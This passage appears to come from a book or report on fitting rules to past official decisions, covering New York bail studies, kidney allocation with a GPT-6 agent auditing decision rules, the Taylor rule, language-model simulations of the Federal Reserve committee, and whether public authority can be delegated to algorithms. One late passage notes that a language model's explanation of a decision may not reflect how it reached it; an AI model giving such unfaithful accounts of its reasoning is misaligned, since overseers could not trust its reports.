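Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions. This "predicted judge" is an inferred rule that ranks defendants by how likely judges are to release people with the same recorded facts. The analysts can then release as many people as the real judges did, starting at the top of the list.

The model that predicted the judges' decisions produced clearly better results than the judges themselves, and the model that predicted outcomes did better still. Goldberg found the same order among clinicians, models of those clinicians and a formula fitted to diagnoses, but his clinicians were only rating test profiles, while these judges were deciding who went to jail.

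As with the clinicians, whatever the judges noticed beyond the recorded facts did not make up for their inconsistency. But the predicted judge copies the judges' weights, so if they gave too little weight to a fact that signals high risk, it does too. A model fitted to outcomes can correct such errors.

The predicted judge should match the judges' decisions more often than the outcome model does, because it was trained only to match them. A court that chose between the two models by their agreement with judges would therefore have picked the one that led to more missed court dates.

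People who favour inferred rules can still find support here, because the rule inferred from the judges' decisions did better than the judges. Copying the judges would have been an improvement even if New York had kept no record of who returned to court, but nobody could have known that without the record.

The average gain also hides differences between judges. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, used the same records to examine the 25 judges who had heard the most cases (243,118 in total). For each judge, they asked whether accurate predictions, given any private information she might have had and a reasonable set of priorities, could explain her decisions. They again used cases heard by lenient judges to help fill the gap in the data. Lenient judges released people who resemble the defendants a strict judge jailed,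 which puts an upper limit on how many of the jailed would have failed to appear.

No such explanation worked for at least 20% of the 25 judges. These judges treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. A statistical rule would have done at least as well as they did under a range of views about how bad jail is compared with a missed court date. The other judges may also have made mistakes, because the test resolves every doubt about what a judge might have known in her favor. Still, the results suggest that a court could find out which of its judges would gain most from advice.

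### Objections to the bail results

A judge who frees a high-risk defendant may have judged the risk correctly and cared about something else. Suppose a mother is likely to miss court because she has nobody to look after her children, and jailing her would put them in care. A judge who releases her has chosen between harms, but a study of missed court dates could count her release as a mistake. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that if judges may care about anything, any pattern of decisions is consistent with perfect prediction. To detect mistakes, researchers have to assume limits on what matters to a judge besides risk. Rambachan and Ludwig tried several, such as allowing only race and age to matter, or only race and whether the charge was a felony. Their result held under each, but the records do not include family circumstances.

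Kleinberg and colleagues partly answered this objection. In their simulations, every category of crime, including violent crime, fell along with missed court dates. That should satisfy a judge who releases fewer people because she fears violence, but not one who was thinking of the children.

Critics also worry about race. When Kleinberg and colleagues let their model rank defendants without restriction, the share of Black and Hispanic people among those jailed rose slightly, from about 89% to 90%. When they required equal release rates for every racial group, failures to appear still fell by about 23%, nearly as much as without that requirement. But a court can release two groups at the same rate and still treat them unequally.

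The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in Broward County, Florida. *Beyond The Algorithm* (Center for Court Innovation, 2019) recounts that ProPublica found similar overall error rates for Black and white defendants. Among people who were not arrested again, however, the score wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often. Leaving race out of the data does not prevent this, because other recorded facts can stand in for it. Estimates from New York suggest that a sophisticated algorithm trained without race would still discriminate against Black defendants. When recorded risk differs between groups, an imperfect score generally cannot have the same false-alarm rate for both groups and also indicate the same risk for members of each, so somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

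The 24.7% figure also came from a simulation in which the rule decided without any judge intervening. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) acknowledge that New York's Criminal Justice Agency, a non-profit, later supported building an algorithm for the city. Rambachan and Ludwig stress that such tools are meant to assist judges, who make the final decision. The effects were much less encouraging elsewhere, when judges saw risk scores. The scores changed little in Dane County, and Albright found that judges' overrides widened racial disparities in Kentucky. In 2020, California's voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment. New York changed its own bail law in 2019, so estimates from 2008 to 2013 may no longer describe its courts.

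The bail study therefore gives strong evidence that a rule copying the judges' decisions was not the best one available, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a court adopted a better one.

### Kidneys that nobody accepts in time

A kidney from a dead donor deteriorates while officials look for a recipient. In the United States, a computer ranks the compatible patients, and an organ procurement organisation (the body that places donated organs in its region) offers the kidney to them in order. Each patient's transplant programme accepts or refuses. In 2023, nearly 30% of recovered kidneys were never transplanted. If officials expect too many refusals, they can skip down the list to a patient whose surgeons may accept the kidney quickly. This "out-of-sequence" offer might save the kidney, but it passes over people with a better claim to it.

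Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate*, built a system to recommend which kidneys should leave the normal order of offers. Their October 2026 preprint uses records of 143,821 kidneys from 2016 to 2019 and 2023 to 2025. The models are trained to predict, from facts about the donor, whether a patient among the first 100 on the list accepted the kidney. About 90% of all acceptances came by that point. A kidney that no one had accepted by then had a 58% chance of being thrown away, compared with 20% at the start of the list. The 100 places include some that automatic filters skip without any doctor considering the offer.

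This label records decisions by surgeons and patients, not how well a transplanted kidney worked. Whether it counts as an outcome depends on who is using it. An official deciding how to offer a kidney needs to predict whether anyone will take it, and Pollack and colleagues defend the label on these grounds. But for the surgeon, a refusal is a judgement that may be wrong. If surgeons are too wary of a certain kind of kidney, the models will correctly predict that it is hard to place, and a careless reader may conclude that it is a poor kidney.

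The kidney study also has a selective labels problem, though in a different form. To study the normal order, Pollack and colleagues excluded donors with a recorded out-of-sequence offer, which removed about 16,000 kidneys. The remaining records show what happened to kidneys that stayed in the normal order, but not whether leaving it early would have found them a patient. In New York, lenient judges' decisions supplied some of the missing outcomes, but the kidney study has no comparable source.

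### One kidney through the formula

Let $p$ be the probability that a patient among the first 100 will accept a kidney. Keeping the kidney in the normal order is a mistake if nobody does, and this mistake costs 1. Sending it out of sequence is a mistake if somebody near the top would have accepted, and this one costs $\beta$ (beta). The expected costs are

$$C_{\text{in}} = 1-p, \qquad C_{\text{out}} = \beta p$$

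The normal order is at least as good when $1-p \le \beta p$, which rearranges to

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\beta}$$

For most of their results, Pollack and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.5, so that needlessly passing over patients is half as bad as leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the queue. The threshold is then 1/1.5, or 2/3, so an official should keep the kidney in the normal order only if the chance of a timely acceptance is at least that high.

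The true $p$ is unknown, so the system works with a range. It uses two models that people can read, a decision tree and a set of 80 if-then rules taken from a much larger collection of trees. For each group of similar kidneys, Pollack and colleagues counted how many had been accepted in time, using only kidneys that were not used in training. They then calculated a 99% confidence interval for the acceptance rate. A model supports an action only if the whole interval for the kidney's group lies on one side of 2/3.

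Some kidneys come from donors with a good overall risk score but have biopsies showing scarring in at least 10% of the tissue between the kidney's filters. The tree puts such a kidney in a group whose rate of timely acceptance lies between 48.6% and 71.0%. At the low end, keeping it in the normal order has an expected loss of 1 − 0.486, or 0.514, while sending it out has an expected loss of half of 0.486, or 0.243, so sending it out is better. At the high end, the losses are 0.290 and 0.355, so keeping it is better. The tree therefore can't determine which action is better. None of the second model's 80 rules covers this kidney either, so the system defers the case to a person. The test data contained 112 kidneys of this kind.

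### What the system resolved

Pollack and colleagues tested the system on another 21,574 kidneys. The system acts when both models recommend the same action, which happened for 79.4% of the kidneys, or when one recommends an action and the other abstains, which happened for 14.2%. It therefore resolved 93.5% of the cases and deferred the other 6.5%, or 1,393 kidneys. Neither model was confident enough to recommend an action for 1,043 of these, and the two models recommended opposite actions for the other 350.

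The study used XGBoost, a more powerful model that people cannot interpret, instead of a clinician to review the deferred kidneys. It therefore gives an idea of how many cases reviewers would have to read, but no evidence of how well they would decide them.

The system can also be wrong on the cases it resolves. When both models agreed, 85% of its recommendations matched what later happened. When only one model backed an action, 57% or 61% did, depending on the model. XGBoost, which stood in for the system on the deferred kidneys, was right 70% of the time, more often than the system was when only one model backed an action.

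Part of this follows from how the formula weighs the two kinds of error. One rule covers a group of older kidneys, of which an estimated 50% to 66% found a taker in time. It sends all of them out of sequence because even 66% is below the threshold. At least half of these recommendations will probably look wrong afterwards, though the formula still favours them. The confidence interval is precise enough to choose an action for the group, but the fate of each kidney remains very uncertain.

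A more cautious version would act only when both models agree. It would defer 20.6% of kidneys and reduce the average cost per decision from 0.143 to 0.135, close to the 0.131 that XGBoost achieved when it decided every case. That reduction again depends on using XGBoost in place of the reviewer. Real experts might do better or worse, and they would have three times as many files to read.

The possible benefit is large. Among kidneys of reasonable quality that officials had thrown away, the system marked 1,920 of 2,738 (70.1%) to leave the normal order early. Pollack and colleagues estimate that, if the same held nationally, the system could have marked about 3,700 of the 8,418 kidneys that went unused in 2023, and they present these as kidneys that someone might have saved. Whether anyone would have accepted them sooner is unknown, and the system does not choose who should receive a kidney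 that leaves the queue. But its error rates imply that it would also have sent about 2,400 of the test kidneys out of sequence even though a patient among the first 100 accepted them. Those patients, or others near them on the list, would have needlessly lost an offer.

### A language model checks the rules

Since the two models consist of readable rules, a doctor could check the rules instead of thousands of separate recommendations. Pollack and colleagues tested this idea by having an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 check the 113 rules behind the resolved cases. The agent chose 18 research papers and two other documents, drew up its own criteria and compared the rules with these sources. It proposed keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for the other eight.

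All eight rules would send kidneys out of sequence, and the agent proposed leaving those kidneys in the normal order. Six of the rules concern acute kidney injury, sudden damage that shows up as a high level of the waste product creatinine in the donor's blood. One covers kidneys with a good overall score but very high creatinine, from donors who did not die from a lack of oxygen. Only between 16% and 53% of these kidneys were accepted in time. The agent cited studies in which injured kidneys, once transplanted, did not necessarily fail sooner than others, so surgeons may have been refusing good organs.

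This was an exploratory exercise, and no hospital or procurement organisation has put the system into use. The researchers had also told the agent to give priority to rules of this type, which helps explain why most of its proposed reversals concern them. The studies the agent cited followed kidneys that surgeons had chosen to transplant. If surgeons accepted only the most promising injured kidneys, the good results may not apply to the ones they refused, just as the behaviour of released defendants may not predict how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

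Even if the medical research is right, the recommendation doesn't necessarily need to change, because the research is about whether surgeons should accept a kidney and the rule predicts whether they will. If the injured kidneys are excellent but surgeons still refuse them, leaving them in the normal order would waste more good kidneys than before. It would be better to send them quickly to a programme that wants them. Reversing the rule makes sense only if surgeons change their minds as well. The discovery is still valuable, but surgeons should hear about it first.

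### Relying on some rules and not others

The audit suggests that a public body could judge a system rule by rule, automating decisions under some rules, sending cases under others to a person and dropping the rest. If the agent's proposals were sound, decisions on 81% of the test kidneys would still qualify for automation. The hardship ministry could likewise use its benefits rule to grant claims from tenants with no savings and several months of arrears, and have an officer decide claims from anyone whose household has recently changed. If a rule later failed, the ministry could withdraw it and leave the others in place.

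The idea fits the kidney results well in one respect. The agent questioned rules covering 32% of the kidneys that only one model had resolved, but 10% of those on which both models agreed. So the cases with weaker statistical support also seemed more doubtful in light of the literature, even though the two checks used different evidence.

But the rules interact. Several of the 80 rules can apply to the same kidney, and the model acts only if all of those rules agree. Withdrawing one rule can therefore make the model give a recommendation where it used to abstain, if other rules still cover the kidney. A ministry would have to rerun its tests after each withdrawal. With 113 rules, each measured at 99% confidence, about one probably has a true rate outside its interval.

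Readable rules also have a drawback. Across all test kidneys, the average cost of the system's decisions was 9.1% higher than XGBoost's. Pollack and colleagues think the readability justifies this. That seems reasonable in kidney allocation, because a person can spot an outdated medical habit in a readable rule but would struggle to find it inside XGBoost. A person could not have reviewed the bail model this way, because it combined many trees. A court could still have relied on it in part, for example to release the defendants with the lowest predicted risk while judges decided everyone else's cases. Canada's immigration department similarly lets its tool approve an applicant's eligibility but never refuse anyone.

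### Somebody has to choose beta

The system referred the kidney with the scarred tissue to a person for a decision because $\beta$ was 0.5. If $\beta$ were 0.25, the threshold would be 0.8, the tree's whole interval would fall below it, and the system would send the kidney out of sequence. If $\beta$ were 2, the threshold would be one third and the kidney would stay in the normal order. The kidney and the evidence are the same in all three cases, so the different outcomes come only from different views of how bad it is to pass over a patient.

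Data about kidneys cannot settle that view. Pollack and colleagues chose 0.5 as their main setting, reported results for values from 0.1 to 9, and suggested that studies of clinicians and procurement staff could inform the choice. Those groups know what a wasted kidney means, but patients near the top of the list lose out when $\beta$ is low, so they have at least as strong a claim to be heard. A single number may also be too simple, because $\beta$ counts every bypassed patient alike, while other research has found socioeconomic differences among the people who receive out-of-sequence kidneys.

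The bail study avoided having to weigh missed court dates against jailing people by holding one of these harms fixed. A rule that jails as many people as before with fewer missed court dates is an improvement however the two harms are weighed, provided that nothing else matters. A court that adopted the rule would have to choose whether to aim for fewer missed dates, fewer people in jail, or some of both, and each option implies a view of how many missed court dates justify jailing one more person.

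Copying past decisions does not avoid the problem either, because the copy adopts the officers' priorities without anyone having stated or defended them. Some people may prefer this because officers' habits come from a statute and long practice, whereas an analyst can choose any number. That is a fair reason to find out what ratio the officers' decisions imply before changing it, but it does not justify leaving the ratio unstated.

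The calculation has the same form in the benefits office. Let $p$ be the probability that a family is in serious need, and suppose that wrongly refusing a family is $w$ times as bad as wrongly paying one. Granting is then better when $p$ is at least $1/(1+w)$. The office should grant claims from 50% upwards if the two mistakes are equally bad, and from 25% if a wrongful refusal is three times as bad. For families between those two figures, the choice of $w$ determines whether they get help. Much software outputs "yes" above 50% by default, so a ministry that never discusses $w$ may end up treating an eviction and a wasted grant as equal harms. If the minister published the value of $w$, members of parliament could ask her to justify it.

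## What interest-rate rules show about changing circumstances

A central bank sets one interest rate for a whole economy, while bail and kidney decisions each concern one person or one organ. In the United States, the central bank is the Federal Reserve, and the twelve voting members of its Federal Open Market Committee meet eight times a year to make this decision. They set a target for the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. In 1993 the economist John Taylor published a one-line formula that closely matched the committee's recent decisions. Economists have since had more than thirty years to see how closely it matched later decisions as the economy changed.

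### The Taylor rule

The formula in Taylor (1993), *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, gives the federal funds rate $i$, in per cent, as

$$i = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p-2) + 2$$

Here $p$ is inflation over the previous four quarters, and $y$ is the output gap, the percentage by which real GDP (national output adjusted for inflation) is above its trend. The 2 in the bracket is the inflation target. The last 2 is the equilibrium real rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation that suits an economy with inflation at its target and output at its trend. In such an economy the rule gives 4%. Because $p$ appears twice, each extra point of inflation adds 1.5 points to the rate. Borrowing then costs more even after adjusting for inflation, which slows spending.

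Taylor did not fit the formula to the committee's decisions, so it is not strictly an inferred rule. He took its general form from research that simulated how well different rules would keep prices and output steady, and chose round numbers as weights because they were easy to discuss. He then compared the formula with the actual rate from 1987 to 1992 and found that it fitted "remarkably well", though he showed this in a chart and gave no measure of the fit. The one large gap came in 1987, when the Federal Reserve cut rates after the stock market crashed. The match is in one respect more impressive than the benefits ministry's 92%, because Taylor did not search for the weights that fitted best. But the comparison covers only about six years, with one recession and a rate that never fell much below 3%.

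Taylor himself warned against applying the formula mechanically. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the price of oil rose from $21 a barrel to a peak of $46. The president's economic advisers estimated that a temporary 50% rise in oil prices would raise the general price level by about 1% and later reduce output by about the same amount. Under the formula, the extra inflation would add 1.5 percentage points to the interest rate, and the lost output would later subtract half a point. Taylor thought raising rates would have been wrong because traders expected the oil shock to pass. The price of oil for delivery in December 1991 had risen by only about $4. The formula doesn't account for how long a price rise will last, so somebody had to judge that.

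### An ordinary year and a deep recession

Suppose inflation is 4% and output is 1% above trend, conditions much like those of the late 1980s. The rule gives

$$4 + 0.5(1) + 0.5(4-2) + 2 = 7.5$$

The record from 1987 to 1992 is some reason to think that the committee would have chosen a rate near 7.5%. Now suppose inflation is 1% and output is 6% below trend:

$$1 + 0.5(-6) + 0.5(1-2) + 2 = -0.5$$

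The Federal Reserve treats zero as roughly the lowest rate it can set, since people can hold cash instead of lending at a loss. The formula offers no guidance on what else to do once the rate reaches that limit. After the 2008 financial crisis, the committee kept its rate near zero and bought large amounts of bonds. Nobody could have predicted this from the formula's earlier match with the committee's decisions, because the committee had not faced the problem in those years.

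The weights also matter more in a deep recession. If the weight on the output gap is 1 instead of 0.5, the rule gives 8% in the ordinary year, only half a point more than before. In the recession it gives −3.5%, three points less. Like rules that fit the same benefits files, two interest-rate formulas can both fit a record of ordinary years, so it may not be possible to choose between them until conditions change.

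### The dispute over low rates

The actual rate was below the rate given by Taylor's formula from 2003 to 2005 and again from about 2011. Taylor argued that the low rates of 2003 to 2005 were a major cause of the housing bubble, and that policy after the crisis was also too loose. In *Getting Back to a Rules-Based Monetary Strategy* (2015), he urged the central bank to return to rules. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, replied in Brookings' *The Taylor Rule*.

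Bernanke changed the formula in two ways. He measured inflation by consumer prices without food and energy, whereas Taylor had used a broader index that also covers items such as investment goods but leaves out imports. He also raised the weight on the output gap to 1. Using only figures that officials had at the time, he found that this version stayed close to the actual rate for two decades. The difference between the two rates in 2003 to 2005 disappeared. For most of the period after the crisis, the formula gave a rate well below zero, so the actual rate, which was near zero, no longer looked too low.

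Bernanke had reasons for both changes. The committee had long preferred to judge inflation by consumer prices, and some later research supported the higher weight. But he conceded that research gave little basis for choosing between 0.5 and 1, and he preferred 1 partly because it best described what the committee was trying to do. A rule chosen because it fits the committee's aims will make the committee look consistent, but it cannot show that the committee was right. Bernanke was also defending decisions he had helped make.

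Taylor's benchmark has its own weaknesses, since he chose its weights for convenience. Bernanke pointed out that rules with the lower weight also tend to make policy in the 1990s look too tight. Share prices soared in that decade, which is hard to reconcile with the view that low rates cause bubbles. Taylor maintained that policy had become less rule-based after 2003, but the economics blog Uneasy Money called this opinion unsupported.

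An outcome test would require knowing what would have happened if rates had been higher in 2003. In New York, researchers could compare lenient and strict judges who saw similar defendants, but the United States had only one federal funds rate in 2003. Economists have to rely on models of the economy, and the models disagree. Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland therefore look for simple rules that give tolerable results in many models, even if they are not the best rules in any of them.

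Even the constant at the end of the formula may have become outdated. EconoSpeak's *Monetary Policy* (2015) quotes Janet Yellen, Bernanke's successor, as saying that the rule's prescription changed significantly if the normal real interest rate was no longer near its historical average. If that rate had fallen from 2% to zero, the original formula would give an answer two percentage points too high at every meeting. Officials could not easily tell at the time whether such a fall would last. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2017), one of its governors recalled that many of the causes of persistently low rates had at first looked temporary. She warned that a policy framework built around the "old" normal could leave inflation below target.

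### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a more general reason to distrust patterns in old data. People act partly on what they expect the government to do, so if the policy changes, the patterns may change too.

Suppose a central bank has always raised rates when inflation picked up. Unions and employers expect inflation to fall back, so they agree on pay rises of 2% even when oil becomes expensive. An analyst who studies those years finds that oil prices hardly affect wages, and advises the bank that it need not react to them. Once the bank stops reacting, the unions expect inflation to last and ask for more. The analyst described the past correctly, but pay rises had stayed at 2% because people expected the bank to act, and following the advice ended that expectation.

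This can happen without the kind of manipulation that spoiled Colombia's poverty score. Landlords might learn that the benefits office always gives a grant at three months of arrears, and stop offering repayment plans before then. Every figure in the files would still be accurate, but the families with three months of arrears would no longer be the same sort as before.

Taylor (2013), in *Policymaking After Rational Expectations*, describes Lucas's work as strengthening the economic case for rules. One reason is that a central bank that decides afresh each time is tempted to promise low inflation, wait until employers and unions have fixed wages, and then cut rates to give the economy a quick boost. Workers who foresee this ask for higher pay at the start, and the country gets the inflation without the boost. A rule that people believe in removes the temptation. This benefit comes from commitment,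 not from resembling past decisions, because a perfect copy of a committee that always gave in to the temptation would also give in.

The benefit also takes time. Taylor warned in 1993 that just after a rule changes, people are unlikely to understand the new policy or believe it will last, and many have signed contracts based on the old one. He recommended that the transition usually be gradual and public. A government could announce a one-line formula, but would find it much harder to announce a rule that exists only inside a trained model, because nobody could work out in advance what the rule would do.

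### Proposals to make the central bank state a rule

The Congressional Research Service's *Formulation of Monetary Policy by the Federal Reserve*, written when Alan Greenspan was chairman, asked whether a simple rule should replace him and his colleagues, and remarked that a surprising number of economists would say yes. Later proposals in Congress were milder. The FORM Act, which the House of Representatives passed in 2015 but which never became law, would have required the Federal Reserve to state its own rule and explain how it differed from a benchmark, which Money and Banking's *Policy rules* (2016) identifies as the original Taylor rule. Taylor and three Nobel laureates signed a letter in favour of making the central bank explain its departures from the rule. Yellen opposed the bill in a letter to congressional leaders.

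Bernanke objected that policy should be "systematic, not automatic". Committee members disagree about the output gap and the equilibrium rate, and he feared that forcing them to agree on single values would close off important debates. Money and Banking adds that when rates are already low, officials may need to cut by more than the rule implies, before rates reach zero and leave no room for further cuts. The central bank might then tolerate slightly high inflation for a while to avoid a much worse slump.

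Supporters can fairly answer the point about low rates by saying that the bill required the committee only to explain departures from the rule, and that it could give these reasons when it departed. But a committee that must justify departing from the rule, but not following it, has an incentive to follow it, just as benefits officers do when managers ask them to justify only their overrides. The incentive would be weaker if the committee also had to explain why following the rule was right.

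The Federal Reserve uses rules as benchmarks. Taylor suggested in 1993 that its staff put his formula's results in the committee's briefing papers, and Bernanke says he often consulted several versions of the formula. Since 2017, the Fed's reports to Congress have usually compared its interest rate with the results of several rules.

Such comparisons are more useful for judging direction than for choosing a rate. Fed Agenda's *Monetary Rules Report* (2026) calculated that on 28 July 2026 the original Taylor rule gave 6.01% and a modified version 4.24%. Two rules based on total spending in the economy gave 4.25% and 3.76%. All four results were above the actual range of 3.50–3.75%, but differed by up to 2.25 points. The next day the committee voted 9–3 to leave the rate unchanged, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The Straits Times' *US Fed hikes rates, sees more tightening in search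 of ‘timelier’ drop* reports that in September it raised the range by a quarter of a point to 3.75–4.00%. Following the original rule strictly would have meant a rise of more than two points.

### Language models that imitate the committee

Researchers have recently tried to reproduce the committee's decisions by having language models play its members. In *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs for Monetary Policy Decision* (2025), simulated members lean towards higher rates ("hawkish") or lower ones ("dovish") and debate before deciding. In *FedSight AI* (2025), Hou, Rao and colleagues gave simulated members economic figures and official reports and had them argue and vote. The researchers report 93.75% accuracy on meetings in 2023 and 2024, which would be 15 of the 16 regular meetings. Such a figure means little if the language model's training data included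 news of the decisions, because the model could have reproduced them from that data.

Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) tested for this problem in *FOMC In Silico*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the economic data available before the meeting and a profile of each voting member based on that person's career and policy leanings. Each simulated member first proposed a rate. The members then discussed the economy, stated the rates they favoured and voted on the chair's proposal. If a majority voted against it, the median of their preferred rates became the decision.

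Kazinnik and Sinclair simulated 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026. The table compares their results with those of three simpler methods. Errors are in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. "Direction" means a rise, a cut or no change.

| Method | Average error, all meetings | Correct direction | Average error, 74 meetings with a change | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
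| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 90.8% | 12.8 | 91.9% |
| Same opinions, combined by a voting formula | 7.5 | 93.1% | 13.6 | 90.5% |
| Always predicting no change | 12.6 | 66.1% | 37.0 | 0% |
| A Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28.4% | 35.0 | 66.2% |

The simulation clearly matches the modern committee more closely than the Taylor rule does, partly because the committee changes rates in small steps, unlike the formula. The simulated members' discussion adds almost nothing to this accuracy, since a mechanical vote on their first opinions does about as well. The simulation's errors were largest when circumstances changed abruptly. In 2022, when the real committee raised rates by 75 basis points at a time to fight inflation, the simulated one typically chose 50. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, it cut the rate to 0.78%, while the real committee cut it almost to zero.

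GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. When asked directly, it correctly recalled the rate change for 97.2% of the meetings. Kazinnik and Sinclair argue that the simulation did not rely on this recall, because nine of its ten largest errors came at meetings for which the model had recalled the change correctly. They also found similar average errors for the 196 meetings before the cutoff (8.2 basis points) and the 22 after it (9.1).

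That comparison is less reassuring than it looks because the later meetings were easier to predict. From the cutoff to June 2026, the Federal Reserve only held or cut its rate, which fell by 175 basis points in total. Always predicting no change would have produced an average error of about 8 basis points, slightly less than the simulation's. Before the cutoff, the same forecast would have been wrong by about 13. The simulation therefore lost its advantage in average error on decisions that could not have been in the model's training data. This does not prove that memory explains the earlier success, because there were only six cuts and the simulation produces unrounded rates, which add small errors even when it correctly predicts no change. But the results provide little evidence that the simulation can predict new decisions better than a very simple rule.

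Forecasts made in advance would be a better test, and the early ones are mixed. In April 2026 Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded predictions of a cut that month and a rise in June, but the committee left the rate unchanged both times. A corrected version of their software gave the right direction for both meetings, though only in hindsight. For an experiment on political pressure, they simulated the July meeting using data from early July. Without any pressure, the simulated committee settled on 3.81%, which implied a rise that the real committee did not make for another seven weeks.

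These accuracy figures are for the rate and do not show that each simulated member votes like the real one. A realistic number of dissenting votes does not show this either, because Kazinnik and Sinclair set the threshold for dissent to match the historical average. In their runs on data from spring 2026, the simulated Lisa Cook was among the members who wanted the lowest rates. In October, the real Cook was one of two members who voted against holding the rate because they wanted to raise it, according to Mint's *Fed holds rates, says more data will help next decision*. Adding her newer speeches might have corrected the profile, but only after she had begun to change her mind in public.

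The experiments also suggest that a rule fitted to a committee's record depends heavily on who sat on the committee. In a scenario with rising unemployment and persistent inflation, Kazinnik and Sinclair filled four of the twelve seats with either hawkish or dovish past officials. The year-end rate differed by 168 basis points between the two versions, although the economic data were the same.

Kazinnik and Sinclair present their system as a way to study the committee. Using it to set rates would be a much harder test than predicting the 218 past meetings. Before each meeting, they reset the system to the actual interest rate, the committee's last statement and the real list of members, so a mistake at one meeting never carried over to the next. If the system replaced the committee, it would have to start each meeting from the results of its own earlier decisions. It would also lose the officials'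 new speeches, which help keep its information about their views up to date.

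## Whether public authority can be delegated to a machine

A simulation that predicted every vote of the Federal Open Market Committee would still have no power to set an interest rate, because Congress gave that power to the committee. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) makes the general point that good performance does not amount to authorisation. People who live under a decision also ask what right somebody had to make it. The benefits ministry has this problem even if its rule passes every test, because Parliament gave the minister and her officers the power to award hardship grants, and a good score on old claims does not transfer that power.

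The ministry could describe its rule as a delegate, which receives authority from the minister as an officer does and becomes the new last link in the chain. It could also describe the rule as an instrument, in which case the authority stays with whoever uses it. Both descriptions can fit the same software, but somebody must be able to control a delegate and hold it to account, while an instrument only has to work and have an owner.

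### Controlling an agent that wants nothing

Political scientists call the person who hands over a task the principal and the person who takes it on the agent. The arrangement goes wrong when the agent wants something different from the principal or conceals what she knows. In a 2000 article, the political scientist Kaare Strøm listed four ways principals guard against this. Before the agent starts, they can select her carefully and write a contract that gives her a stake in doing the job well. Afterwards, they can require her to report, and they can let outsiders such as courts and auditors check her work. Strøm argued that parliamentary systems depend heavily on selection, since parties watch politicians for years before making them ministers.

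An officer's contract gives her personal reasons to do what the ministry wants, such as a salary, the hope of promotion and the fear of dismissal. Rewards, threats and bribes have no effect on an inferred rule. The ministry instead controls the formula that its analysts minimise, and that formula can be wrong even if nobody misbehaves. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) treats this as a new kind of conflict between principal and agent, which has a technical cause rather than a motive but still needs correcting. An officer with orders to follow past practice may still ring her manager when the orders would put a family on the street, but the rule will refuse the family without any such check.

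Selection works better, because the ministry can test a rule on thousands of claims before adopting it, far more than it could give a job applicant, and a fixed rule gives the same answers after the test as during it. But managers also choose officers for how they are likely to act in unforeseen situations, which they judge partly from knowing them. A test shows only how the rule handles the kinds of claim in the sample.

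Computers can report decisions better than most officers in one way, because they can log every decision with the facts used and the version of the rule then in force. If the rule is readable, the log also contains the complete reason for the decision, such as savings above the limit. But a manager can ask an officer why savings should count against a particular family, and the officer can admit that they should not. A language model can answer the same question, though its answer may have little to do with how it reached its result, and nobody has vouched for its truth.

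Outside checks restrain officers partly through fear of being found out, which has no effect on software. But software can be corrected far more thoroughly, since one court ruling could lead to a code change that alters every later decision. This depends on someone being able to make the change. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* points out that a supplier's standard product may limit what a public body can alter, and that a body that has let its own experts go may find it hard to take the task back. A ministry can usually replace an officer it dismisses, but it may be unable to stop using its software if none of its remaining staff know how to decide a claim.

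So a ministry can control an inferred rule about as well as it controls its officers, and in some respects better. But only people exercise that control, and the rule cannot be held accountable for the decisions it produces, so one of these people has to be finally accountable for them.

### The machine as an instrument

Coglianese and Lehr defend American agencies' use of machine learning on roughly this ground. Their longer 2017 article, *Regulating by Robot*, considers the constitutional limits on delegating legislative power. Congress may give such power to an agency only with an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and the Supreme Court has objected most strongly when the power went to private parties, who might use it to benefit themselves. Coglianese and Lehr reply that an algorithm has no interests of its own. It also cannot be fitted until someone has stated its goal mathematically,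 which is more precise than most statutes. If officials choose the goal and can change it, the algorithm resembles the measuring devices agencies already use, and an inspector who fines a factory because of a pollution monitor's reading has not delegated any authority to the monitor.

The comparison is convincing where people already agree on what to measure. Everyone knows what a pollution monitor should record, and a second monitor can show whether the first is broken, but there is no second instrument to check a measurement of "serious need".

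The argument also suits some rules better than others. If the ministry fits its rule to evictions, an official must first have decided that the aim is to prevent evictions, and parliament can question her about that. An inferred rule is meant only to match the officers' decisions. Its formula is precise, but it can be produced without anyone having said what "serious need" means, so nobody may ever have decided what the policy should be.

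A ministry could repair this by printing the fitted rule, having lawyers and experienced officers review it, and issuing it as the minister's own guidance. She could then defend each line or strike it out. This is easy with a one-page rule, but with a model made up of thousands of numbers, she would only be agreeing to stand behind something that nobody could read. Ministers do sign long regulations without reading every page, but somebody in the department has read them.

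### Where discretion goes

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis traced how officials' discretion changed as Dutch agencies automated student grants and traffic fines. In a street-level office, an official meets the citizen and weighs the case. In a screen-level office, she enters the facts into a computer that steers her towards an answer. In a system-level office, software decides the routine cases, and the remaining staff build it, manage it or answer the public's questions. Caseworkers have lost most of their discretion by then, but the software's designers still have to choose how to turn the law into code.

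Whoever builds the hardship ministry's table has to decide whether an adult son's wages count as household income and whether an empty savings box means no savings. These decisions affect families, even though they look like questions about data. If the software treats an empty box as zero, a family may get a grant, but if it treats the form as incomplete, the family may wait for months. A caseworker would have settled the question by telephone, and only for that family.

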